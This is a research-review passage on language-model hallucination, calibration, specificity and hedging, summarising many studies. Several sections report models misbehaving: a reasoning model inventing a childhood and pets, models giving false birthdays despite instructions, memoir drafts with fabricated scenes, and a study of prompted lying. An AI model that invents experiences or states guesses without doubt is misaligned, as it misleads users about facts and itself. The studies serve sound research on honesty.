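Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which researchers include the scoring rule in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, with a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*) for mistakes. (For a threshold of 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Some human exams have worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Without a stated threshold, no single model could do best under every penalty, because harsher penalties favor more cautious models. With a stated threshold, one model could in principle adapt to all of them. Researchers could check whether it does by comparing its answers and errors at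 different thresholds.

They want this change in the established tests, since a few separate tests for hallucination would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. Giving models access to a search engine would not remove the problem either, because the tests would still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it does not measure how much of a given model's overconfidence comes from test scores. The three possible outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know") are also crude, with no obvious place for "probably 1931" or for an answer that gives only the decade.

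A guess can be neither honest nor dishonest. A model that gives three different birthdays in three attempts has no consistent belief for its answer to contradict, so its answer is not a lie. But stating "3 July" without expressing doubt isn't honest under the strict definition either. Binary grading can reward such statements without anyone intending to deceive the user.

### What a model has in place of memory

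According to reality monitoring, truthful testimony is detailed because the speaker perceived the event. A language model has perceived none of the events in its training text. It has the numbers that pretraining adjusted and the text of the current conversation. The numbers can work rather like a good memory for facts that the training text repeats often, such as Einstein's birthday, which large models seldom get wrong. But they also let a model describe the smell of diesel on a ferry crossing, because many passengers have written about it. The model produces such a description in the same way whether or not the crossing took place.

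Psychologists also use "reality monitoring" for a person's ability to tell what they perceived from what they imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a standard test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. On each trial, the model had to either copy the second word of a pair or supply a second word when given only the first. It then had to state whether the second word had been given to it or was its own, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

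When the question came directly after the word, all six models identified their own words every time. They were less reliable on words from outside, with a worst result of 47.9%, about what guessing would give. Many of these mistakes began when the model miscopied the word, replacing it with another.

When the models worked through a whole series of pairs before answering questions about their sources, average accuracy on their own words fell to 47.6%, against 66.4% for words from outside. Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 38.5% and 76.3%. In most models, this gap largely reflected a tendency to answer "external" rather than better memory for outside words. Without feedback, one version of Gemma got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. Only Llama 3.3 could distinguish the two sources well.

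Ranjan and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to the word still being visible in the text. This is more like rereading a note than recognising a memory. The experiment used isolated words and only older open models, so its results may not apply to how current systems handle a long document or conversation. The researchers also kept the software's default limit on how much text a model could take in. If a series of trials exceeded that limit, the model could no longer see the earlier pairs, and its failure would be weak evidence about its ability to judge sources. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt a remark such as "as you mentioned earlier", since a model may attribute its own invention to the user.

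### Invented memories

A model may be asked to write personal memories without having any real scenes to draw on. In 2025, Heather Renze used ChatGPT to draft a gift book of 366 first-person anecdotes about her life, one for each day of the year. The documented inputs were a template, two sample entries containing personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her records. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026), an AI auditor then compared the central scene of each entry with her memoirs, her other writing, transcripts of her talks and similar sources.

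| Verdict on the scene | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated by the records | 12 | 3.3% |
| Real person or setting, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| No connection to the records | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted by the records | 19 | 5.2% |

The corroborated scenes were mostly well-known parts of Renze's career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee. The contradicted ones included children she does not have and a history of ocean sailing. Most of the others combined a real employer, city or acquaintance with a scene that nobody could confirm. Someone who checked only the easiest details, such as whether Renze had worked at Evernote, would find that they were true and might then believe an unsupported story about a night there.

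Newer models did no better with the same inputs. For a sample of 60 days, neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 5 produced any corroborated scenes. GPT-5.4 was then given relevant excerpts from Renze's records and told to use only corroborated material and to admit when it did not know. This raised the number of corroborated scenes to 10 of 60, but the model still often went beyond the facts in the excerpts.

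The audit has serious limits. It covers one person, who is also the study's author, and AI systems assigned the verdicts, although Renze ruled on four disputed matters herself. Two more AI raters agreed with the original auditor in 95% and 98% of sampled cases about whether a scene was corroborated. They agreed much less often on the four categories, so the 62% figure for real settings with invented scenes is rough. A scene that nobody recorded may still have happened, so the 96.7% of scenes that failed verification were not necessarily all false. The task also encouraged invention, because it required 366 anecdotes from a model that had hardly any to draw on. A language model drafted the paper, and an outside reviewer noticed that an earlier version wrongly said only people had assigned the verdicts.

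Models also invent personal memories. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, examined conversations in which a user described a personal experience and asked the model to respond in kind. In about 40% of its turns, a reasoning model invented a past of its own, including pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. It still did so in 22% of turns with only a plain assistant prompt, so instructions to play a companion cannot explain the whole effect. Telling the model it had no past reduced the rate to 1%, while an unrelated rule had no such effect.

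How often the model invents personal experiences depends heavily on the conversation. The rate was almost zero in an earlier set of messages, where users expressed reliance on the model but did not invite it to share experiences. These claims are easier to classify as inaccurate than as dishonest. No language model has had a childhood, so Chen can count every claim about one as false without checking records, and treats each as deception in itself. But the experiment did not establish what the model represented as true when it wrote about its childhood. The instruction may have led the model to use a fact it already represented, or merely ruled out one style of reply.

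### What a model has in place of mental effort

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, whether the token belongs to a true date or a false one. An invented surveyor's report therefore takes no more calculation than a real one, and a longer list of complications only takes more tokens. Criteria-based content analysis, by contrast, assumes that a rich, coherent story is hard to invent. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that models can also rewrite other people's lies so that they carry the cues of truth.

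Reasoning models can put more work into some answers than others by writing more intermediate text. People tend to respond more slowly when they lie, and models might similarly use more reasoning tokens. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three models answered 210 multiple-choice questions many times over while playing a truth-teller, a liar or someone indifferent to the truth. The models nearly always gave the right answer when playing the truth-teller and a wrong one when playing the liar. They used the fewest reasoning tokens when playing the truth-teller.

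| Model | Truthful reasoning compared with lying | Truthful reasoning compared with indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10% shorter | 9% shorter |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% shorter | 52% shorter |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68% shorter | 75% shorter |

Gemma sometimes skipped its reasoning altogether, and did so in 28% of truthful answers but only 6% of lies.

The difference in reasoning between lying and telling the truth fits the theory that a liar has to find the truth and suppress it. In some of the reasoning, the model identifies the right option, rules it out and then chooses among the others. The results for indifference do not fit the theory. Morales and colleagues expected the indifferent role to require the least reasoning, because someone who doesn't care about the truth has no need to work it out. It required more reasoning than telling the truth in all three models, and more than lying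 in Qwen.

A simpler explanation is that both untruthful roles were odd instructions. Some of Qwen's reasoning discussed what a liar or an indifferent speaker was supposed to do, and whether the prompt was a test of its safety training. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation. They also compared averages over many answers and did not test whether the length of a single piece of reasoning could identify a lie.

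Even a reliable link between lying and longer reasoning would not justify trusting detail on the grounds that lying takes mental effort. The models in this experiment answered with a single letter, so the answer itself showed no sign of the extra work. And a model that makes up a birthday because its training text lacked the real one has no known truth to suppress, so there is no reason to expect its error to take the extra steps that lying is supposed to require.

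### What a model has in place of fear of being checked

The verifiability approach depends on the liar having something to lose and expecting that somebody may investigate. A language model in conversation loses nothing if the user looks up a false citation, so any deterrent has to come from training. If graders looked up sources and marked down invented ones, post-training should have made such sources rarer. If they only read the answer, an invented source could have scored as well as a real one, or better than no source.

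People learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences, as Kalai and colleagues point out, whereas developers mostly judge models by tests that work like school exams. This may help explain why hallucinations contain details that a careful liar would avoid. The chatbots in the dissertation example gave a title, a university and a year, any of which could expose the error. A model's false answer may therefore contain as much checkable detail as a true one, or more.

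A user can still put a warning in the prompt, since the wording of a prompt affects the reply. The effect of such warnings seems to vary a great deal. In Chen's experiment, one instruction nearly eliminated invented childhoods, but DeepSeek-V3 gave false birthdays even though the prompt asked it to answer only if it knew. In the memoir audit, 50 of 60 scenes failed verification despite an instruction to use only corroborated facts. An honest person who is warned can recall more details, but a model has true details to add only if its training text, the prompt or a search supplies them.

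### What a model has in place of awareness of gaps

An eyewitness can often tell that she had a poor view. The nearest equivalent in a language model is its intrinsic confidence, which a single sampled answer does not show. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a model's internal activity contains information about whether its answer is likely to be right. This information reaches the user only if training has also connected it to words such as "I am not sure".

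A base model expresses doubt where similar texts do, and people hedge out of politeness or professional habit as well as ignorance. Sampling does not itself connect these expressions to the model's own uncertainty. Post-training can strengthen or weaken this connection, and a scoring rule that gives no credit for doubt does little to preserve it.

The experiments by Ranjan and colleagues show that a model's stated confidence can easily fail to match its performance. When the models judged each word immediately, they tended to give higher confidence ratings to correct judgements. After the delay, the average ratings for right and wrong judgements differed by only 0.001 of a point on the six-point scale. The choice of model made far more difference, with the odds of a higher rating about 40 times greater for the most confident model than for the least confident.

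Feedback made Llama 3.3 better at telling its own words from those it had received, but did not restore the connection between its confidence and its accuracy. Across all its answers, a wrong judgement was now more likely than a right one to have the higher confidence rating. This was largely because its confidence differed between the two kinds of word. Among only the words it had received, its ratings tracked accuracy better than before. Someone who saw only the ratings could not have known this and would have trusted the wrong answers more.

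## Whether more specific answers are more often correct

Each detail in an answer is another chance to be wrong. If an answer has five details, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

The chance that an answer is entirely correct falls as it includes more details. If each detail has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 20 details has about a 12% chance of containing no mistakes.

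In practice, errors are seldom independent. Training text that gives a woman's birthday often gives her birthplace and university too, so a model may get all of them right or all of them wrong. If each of five details is right 90% of the time and the errors always occur together, all five will be right in 90% of answers. If no answer contains more than one error, all five will be right in only half. Independent errors give 59%, which lies between these extremes.

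### When detail is informative

This arithmetic applies when comparing an answer with a shorter version of itself. Readers more often compare an exact answer to one question with a vague answer to another. Whether the exact answer deserves more trust depends on when the model gives exact answers.

Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 600 people out of 1,000. If it gives an exact date for everyone, 600 dates are right and practically all the others are wrong. Readers can't use exactness to pick out the right answers, because the wrong ones are just as exact. Suppose a second model has learned the same 600 birthdays but gives an exact date for only 540 of them, and for 80 of the 400 it hasn't learned. For everyone else it names a decade. Of its 620 exact dates, 540 are right, or 87%. It gives exact dates for 90% of the birthdays it has learned and 20% of those it hasn't, a likelihood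 ratio of 4.5.

The second model's vague answers may be right as often as its exact ones. If it gives the correct decade for 342 of the remaining 380 people, its vague answers are 90% accurate. An exact answer is a strong sign that the model has learned the date, but a simple comparison of the two groups would suggest that exact answers are slightly less likely to be correct. A study of specificity therefore has to separate whether an answer is true as worded from whether the model has learned the fact in that much detail.

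### How researchers measure specificity and correctness

Long answers usually mix true and false details, so researchers split them into single claims and check each one. The input is a text and a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and the output is the share of claims that the source supports. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, built checks of this kind for nine tasks, including biographies, computer code and scientific references. Their hallucination score for a response is

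unsupported claims ÷ all claims,

averaged over the responses in which the model attempted an answer. In biographies, 13% of GPT-4's claims were unsupported, against 69% for the worst of the 14 models, all of them now several generations old.

The checker is often a language model and makes mistakes. In three of the tasks, its verdicts agreed with human ones on 83% to 92% of sampled items. The score also doesn't measure how much information a text contains, so a biography stating only that its subject was born somewhere and had a career would get a perfect score.

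To measure both accuracy and specificity, researchers can write several correct answers to each question. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, did this for 12,452 questions in a set called GRANOLA-EQ. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the list runs from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list. Its informativeness is

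exp(−λ(*i* − 1)),

where *i* is the position of the match and λ controls how quickly coarser answers lose value. The most exact answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

A language model wrote the coarser answers, using short descriptions from the public database Wikidata. When the researchers examined 124 questions by hand, they found no false answers, but some were trivial ("a music label", for a question about which music label represents a singer) and others were at the wrong level of detail. Coarse answers are also easier to guess, which is a more basic problem. A model that has no information about a person with a Russian-sounding name can guess that he was born in Russia, and will often be right.

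Both methods need a trusted source or a list of correct answers. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) introduces a specificity score that needs neither. A program picks out the phrases in a text that refer to things and places each one in a mathematical space where general concepts lie near the centre and specific ones further out. It also measures each phrase's distance from 999 fixed reference points, and a statistical model trained on GRANOLA-EQ turns these measurements into a score. Lower scores mean finer detail. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

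The program correctly ranked pairs of GRANOLA-EQ answers to the same question 89% of the time, but it does less well on freer text. Ellinger and Groh compared it with human judgements of 162 pairs of answers and found only fair agreement (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Counting words did better, at 0.38. The program also doesn't check facts, and its score measures how specifically a text names things, not how much it says. For example, adding "and set a new record" to "The skateboarder won the competition" conveys more without naming anything more specifically.

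A probe looks inside the language model instead. Checking claims is slow, because one sentence can yield tens of claims that each need several searches. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, wanted to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model was still writing. Their probe takes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, and outputs the probability that the token belongs to something invented:

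*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*).

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** and *b* are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

The examples came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web and labelled each name, date or citation as supported or not. These labels are noisy: in a test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling process caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. A probe can also miss a false connection between real things, such as a real scientist placed at a real university where she never worked. It also needs access to the model's activations, which chatbot users do not have.

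### How specific models are by default

Older models behaved much like the first model in the birthday example. Yona and colleagues tested two versions of Google's PaLM 2 and found that accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. The larger version gave the most exact answer on the list 49.5% of the time and a correct but coarser one 5.6% of the time. The other 44.9% were wrong at every level. They also asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born, and it answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so only the year was right.

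Ellinger and colleagues tested newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and several versions of Qwen3, on 16,689 questions from four existing tests. The table gives the average specificity scores, where lower numbers mean finer detail.

| Outcome | Question | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70.1 | 59.4 | 69.6 |
| Wrong | 65.4 | 45.8 | 66.0 |
| No answer attempted | 67.2 | 48.7 | 72.5 |

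The wrong answers were slightly more specific than the correct ones. This is weak evidence that a more specific answer to a given question is more likely to be wrong, because the questions differed too. The reference answers show that the models mostly failed on questions that called for finer detail, and such questions are harder.

The wrong answers were coarser than the questions called for. On average they scored about 20 points above the reference answer, compared with about 10 for correct answers, although part of this gap between response and reference may come from comparing whole replies with short phrases. Ellinger and colleagues used the gap to predict which responses failed and got an AUC of 0.62. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. Readers can't use even this modest predictor, because they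 would need the right answer to calculate the gap.

### Making specificity follow confidence

Specificity becomes more useful if a model gives fine detail only when it is confident. Yona and colleagues had PaLM 2 answer each question several times, then asked a language model what the answers had in common. This would reduce the three dates for Bils to "1958". With this method, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points instead of 5.

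For the smaller version of PaLM 2, combining answers reduced the share of wrong answers from 50% to a little over a third. A prompt that let the model say "I don't know" did about as well, but the model declined to answer about 20% of the questions, compared with 7% when it combined answers. The larger version gave far fewer exact answers about obscure subjects than about famous ones, but its accuracy hardly fell when correct answers at any level of detail were counted. It may have known the broad facts about obscure people or guessed well.

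Jiang, Liu and Van Durme added a statistical guarantee in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answer each question 100 times and grouped the answers by meaning. Starting with the most common answer, they built a set by adding the groups closest to it until the set covered a chosen share of the 100 samples. GPT-4o then wrote a claim that included everything in the set and nothing outside it.

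The share of samples to cover, λ, controls how vague the answers become. The researchers measured the error rate at each value of λ on questions with known answers, and used a statistical test to find values for which

P(*R*(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

*R*(λ) is the average error rate on new questions and ε is the highest rate the user will accept. The small probability α allows for an unlucky choice of test questions. The guarantee covers only questions drawn from the same source as the test questions, and it limits only the average error rate, so errors could still be common for some kinds of question.

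When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model's most exact answer was Kiev, which is wrong. "A major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but dropping "central or eastern" made it true. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, the small Llama model became more accurate than GPT-4o by giving vaguer answers. That comparison favors the method, because the grader accepted any relevant claim consistent with the correct answer. The answers also became steadily less informative as λ rose. One of the researchers checked the rewritten claims for 53 questions, and the results (precision 0.81, recall 0.91) suggest that the claims should have excluded about a fifth of the sampled answers that fitted them.

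If the method worked perfectly, it would make each answer just vague enough that all answers were equally reliable. An exact answer would then be no more likely to be true than a vague one, but it would show that the model's samples agreed closely.

Sampling 100 answers takes a lot of compute, so Ellinger and Groh trained models to choose the right level of detail in a single attempt. They took the most specific value that a model's samples agreed on, rewrote the samples to state only that value, and trained the model on the results. When the samples had too little in common, they trained it to say "I don't know". They then tested four models on the birth and death dates of well-known people.

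For comparison, they also cut the untrained models' dates to a fixed level of precision, chosen afterwards to give the best score. This was the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the others. A correct answer scores up to 100 depending on how exact it is, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −100.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: fixed level | Accuracy: trained | Score: untrained | Score: fixed level | Score: trained |
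|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% | 87% | 56% | −74 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 75% | 70% | −24 | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 84% | 70% | 20 | 29 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 83% | 63% | −3 | 30 | 16 |

Cutting Ministral's dates to the year almost doubled its accuracy, so more than half of the answers marked wrong had contained the right year. Some of these may have been marked wrong only because the reference gave no day to check. Ministral and Qwen scored better with training than with the fixed level, because after training they could still give a full date when their samples agreed on one. Gemma, the largest model, did better with the fixed level.

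Training also linked specificity to confidence on other kinds of questions. Ellinger and Groh compared the quarter of answers in which each model had been least confident before this training with the quarter in which it had been most confident. On new questions from GRANOLA-EQ, the odds that training had made Qwen's answer less specific were about 11 times as high in the least confident quarter. For LFM2.5 on SimpleQA, they were only 1.3 times as high.

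This makes exactness a better sign of what a model believes, but it improves accuracy only if the belief is true. If a model had learned the misprinted cost of the bridge, this training would teach it to keep giving that figure. Training can also lead a model to answer when abstaining would be better. On the new GRANOLA-EQ questions, Gemma's accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but the untrained version still did better under a grading rule that ranked abstentions above errors. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where it did better, the trained version had given a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

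### Invented names and references

Obeso and colleagues asked models for long answers with as many names, numbers and dates as possible, so all the answers were full of detail, some real and some invented. For Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe separated real from invented details with an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also slightly adjusted the language model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated samples, reached only 0.71.

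At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real details, the better probe flagged 72% of invented ones. Passing is fairly good evidence that a detail is real, since 90% of real details pass but only 28% of invented ones do, a likelihood ratio of 3.2. The same calculation for semantic entropy gives 1.5. So the model's activations contain information about which details are real that a reader cannot get from the wording.

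When the researchers used a probe to stop Llama from answering SimpleQA questions it was likely to get wrong, they had to give up about half of its correct answers to reduce errors by a worthwhile amount. The probes are also better evidence of accuracy than of honesty. A probe trained on one model worked nearly as well on another model's text, even though it had no access to what that model represented as true.

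Citations are a useful kind of detail to study because anyone can look them up. Ravichander and colleagues gave 14 models 1,780 prompts asking for references to support false claims, such as the claim that chloroquine cures COVID-19. They then searched Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, for each title the models supplied. The share of titles not found ranged from 33% for GPT-4 to 78% for Mistral 7B.

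These rates don't show how often current models invent references in ordinary use. The models tested are old, and asking for evidence of something false makes invention more likely, since there may be no good study to cite. Checking titles can also make a model look better than it is, because a real paper may not support the claim it is cited for. Ravichander and colleagues left that kind of error for later work.

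The same models rarely invented software packages, the ready-made components that a program imports by name. When they wrote Python code, at most 7% of the packages they named were missing from the official index. Package names were far more reliable than paper titles, though both are easy to check. For eight of the models, 38% to 72% of the invented package names appeared in large text collections that the researchers treated as the models' actual or likely training data, sometimes as the name of a local file or a function.

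### Whether false answers tell better stories

False answers may have a different style from true ones. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) measured how much replies in three sets of conversations resembled stories. A program was trained on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or not, and its estimate of the probability that a reply was a story served as the reply's "narrativity" score. The last column below converts each difference, using the formula given earlier, into the share of replies that someone could classify correctly from the score alone.

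| Conversations | Who wrote the false replies | False replies | Truthful replies | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 61% |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 | 60% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 | 52% |

In FaithDial, the false replies were also more story-like than the annotators' corrected versions. But people wrote those false replies, so they are poor evidence about language models. FaithDial's truthful replies also include generic and uncooperative ones, which would be less story-like anyway. In the set where ChatGPT wrote every false reply, there was almost no difference between false and truthful replies.

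Narrativity is also different from specificity. "I once had a dog who loved the beach" has the beginnings of a story but no details a reader could check, while the date and cost of a bridge are exact but don't tell a story. The study gives some reason to be cautious about a smooth narrative, but it doesn't show that false answers contain more precise or checkable details. Sui and colleagues think the tendency towards narrative could be useful, since people rely on stories to make sense of things.

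### A detail as evidence and a detail to check

The presence of a verifiable detail may be evidence that an answer is true, and the detail also gives the reader something to look up. When a language model supplies the detail, its presence may be almost worthless as evidence, but looking it up is just as useful whatever caused the model to include it.

Confirming that a cited source exists rules out only one kind of error. If the county surveyor published no report for 1931, the citation in the bridge example is false and the figure is unsupported. If the report exists, the reader still has to check whether it gives the cost as £412,000 and whether that sum is for the right bridge. A reader who stops after confirming that the report exists may trust the answer more than that check justifies.

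Checking one detail helps in judging the others only if errors tend to occur together. If errors are independent in the answer with five details, each 90% likely to be right, confirming one detail leaves the chance that the other four are all right at 66%. If the model gets either everything or nothing right on a given subject, checking one detail shows whether the rest are right.

The best details to check are therefore those a model would be unlikely to guess correctly. Confirming that Renze had worked at Evernote, for instance, did little to support the scenes in her AI-written memoir. Confirming that a man with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia is likewise weak evidence that the model knows which town he was born in.

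## Whether a model's hedges track its confidence

A reader can infer a model's confidence from its hedges only if the model hedges more when it is less sure. Even then, its hedged statements may not be false more often than its unhedged ones.

### Two kinds of calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. It is faithfully calibrated if the confidence its words convey matches its intrinsic confidence in each answer. Testing calibration requires an answer key, but testing faithful calibration requires only the model's wording and its repeated answers to the same question.

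A model's stated confidence can match its overall accuracy without tracking its confidence in each answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and starts every answer with "I'm about 60% sure". On 500 questions its samples nearly always agree, and 450 of those answers are right. On the other 500 its samples vary widely, and 150 answers are right. In total, 60% of its answers are right, so its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it uses the same words for stable answers and near-guesses, so a reader can't use them to tell the two apart. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a similar example to separate calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A constant 60% provides no discrimination, so its AUC is 0.5.

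The misprinted cost of the bridge is the opposite case: the model's unhedged wording matches its confidence, but the figure is wrong. If a fifth of a model's unhedged statements rested on mistakes like this, its wording would still reflect its confidence faithfully, but the model would be badly calibrated. Faithful calibration is therefore closer to honesty than ordinary calibration, which is closer to accuracy.

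Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can remove. They argue that faithfulness is the easier goal, because a model only has to detect that its own confidence is 0.6 and choose words to match, without finding out whether the answer is true. This is plausible as a claim about what training could achieve, since everything the model needs is inside it, but current models fall well short.

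### Estimating intrinsic confidence

To estimate intrinsic confidence, researchers take a sentence from the reply, have the model answer the question K more times, count the answers that contradict the sentence, and subtract their share from 1:

conf = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ K).

Suppose a model states that a bridge cost £412,000 and then answers the question 20 more times. Thirteen answers give the same figure, four give a different one and three don't mention the cost. If only contradictions count, the model's confidence is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, count an answer that neither confirms nor contradicts the claim as half a contradiction. That raises the total to 5.5 and lowers the confidence to 1 − 5.5/20 = 0.725.

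A second language model usually compares the answers and seems to do this well. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) checked 100 examples by hand and found a correlation of 0.97 between their own confidence scores and those based on the model's comparisons.

The estimate is still rough for any one sentence. If a model contradicts itself 20% of the time, 20 samples give a standard error of about 0.09, so a second batch could easily put its confidence at 0.7 or 0.9 instead of 0.8. This error is much smaller in averages over thousands of sentences.

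### Scoring wording against confidence

To compare a model's hedges with its confidence, researchers also need to express the hedges as numbers. Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability a reader would give that the claim is true, judging only from the response. A claim stated without a hedge scores close to 1. In a survey of how people understand phrases about probability, the median interpretation was 95% for "almost certain", 70% for both "likely" and "probably", 50% for "about even" and 20% for "unlikely".

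The faithfulness of a response with *n* claims is then

1 − (1/*n*) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|,

where dec(A) is the decisiveness of claim A and conf(A) is the model's intrinsic confidence in it. Suppose a model states the bridge's opening date flatly, with a confidence of 0.95, and adds that it "probably" cost £412,000, with a confidence of 0.80. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, and the response scores 0.925. The formula penalises a needless hedge as much as a missing one.

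A simple average of these scores would favour models that are nearly always confident, since they could state everything flatly and lose little. The 2024 study therefore sorts answers into ten bands of confidence and gives each band equal weight. This is the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG:

cMFG = E[faithfulness | conf = *v*], averaged over *v* from 0 to 1.

A model that never hedges scores 0.5, because its faithfulness at a confidence of *v* is also *v*, and the average of *v* is 0.5.

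Yona and colleagues tested five models on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, none of the models hedged, although they often gave conflicting answers when sampled again. The table gives the scores on PopQA, a set with many questions about obscure people and works.

| Model | No instruction to hedge | Told to hedge when unsure | Told to hedge and shown examples |
|---|---|---|---|
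| Gemini Nano | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Ultra | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Telling models to give a vaguer answer when unsure left the scores between 0.51 and 0.53. Gemini Ultra had the best result, 0.70, but that result disappeared when the researchers added worked examples to the prompt.

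Even a score of 0.70 is weaker evidence than it appears that a model's hedges track its confidence. The study treats 0.5 as the score for a model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence. That baseline is correct for a model that is always decisive, but too low for one that always half-hedges. If a model described every answer as having "about an even chance" of being right, its decisiveness would stay at 0.5, the average gap between its decisiveness and its confidence would be 0.25, and it would score 0.75. A rise from 0.54 to 0.70 could therefore come from a model hedging more often, without hedging more on the answers it is less confident in. The plots of individual answers are consistent with this, showing only a weak relation between decisiveness and confidence in two of the best-scoring cases.

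The decisiveness scores are also open to doubt. Liu and colleagues rewrote 300 answers to include common hedges and compared several scoring methods with human ratings of those hedges. The 2024 method had a correlation of 0.21 with the human ratings, compared with 0.67 for their own method. This weakens comparisons between middling scores, but not the finding that the models never hedged without being prompted to, because detecting whether an answer hedges at all doesn't require a fine scale.

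### Whether a model uses its hedges consistently

All these scores depend on how people understand a hedge. A model might use "perhaps" where a person would write "almost certainly", and a reader who knew the habit could still learn from it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this more lenient standard. They defined the marker internal confidence (MIC) of a hedge as the model's average confidence in the sentences where the hedge appears:

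MIC(E) = (1/S) Σ conf(*s*),

where the sum covers the S sentences *s* that contain hedge E in the model's answers to one task. If "probably" appears in four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its MIC is 0.75. The absence of any hedge counts as a marker with its own MIC.

The researchers calculated these values for 13 models on 11 datasets, including trivia, science exams, common sense and the detection of invented answers. They told the models to hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence. They excluded any hedge that a model used fewer than ten times, and switched off extended reasoning or, where they couldn't, kept it to a minimum. The results therefore concern hedging on request in short answers, and models that hedge unprompted may behave differently.

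Their main metrics are:

- Error within a task. They calculate each hedge's MIC on one part of a dataset, then measure how far it is, on average, from the model's confidence in individual sentences from another part.
- Error across tasks. The measurement is the same, but the second set of sentences comes from a different dataset.
- Variation across tasks. This is the standard deviation of one hedge's MIC over the datasets, divided by its mean. A low value means that the hedge keeps its meaning.
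- Spread within a task. This is the same ratio for all of a model's hedges on one dataset. A low value means that different hedges go with nearly the same confidence.
- Rank agreement. This is the correlation between the order of a model's hedges on one dataset and on another, where 1 means an identical order.

Two further metrics measure how MIC correlates with the model's accuracy and with its cMFG across datasets. The table shows the results for seven of the models. The last column leaves out unhedged sentences.

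| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Spread within a task | Rank agreement | Rank agreement, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
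| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

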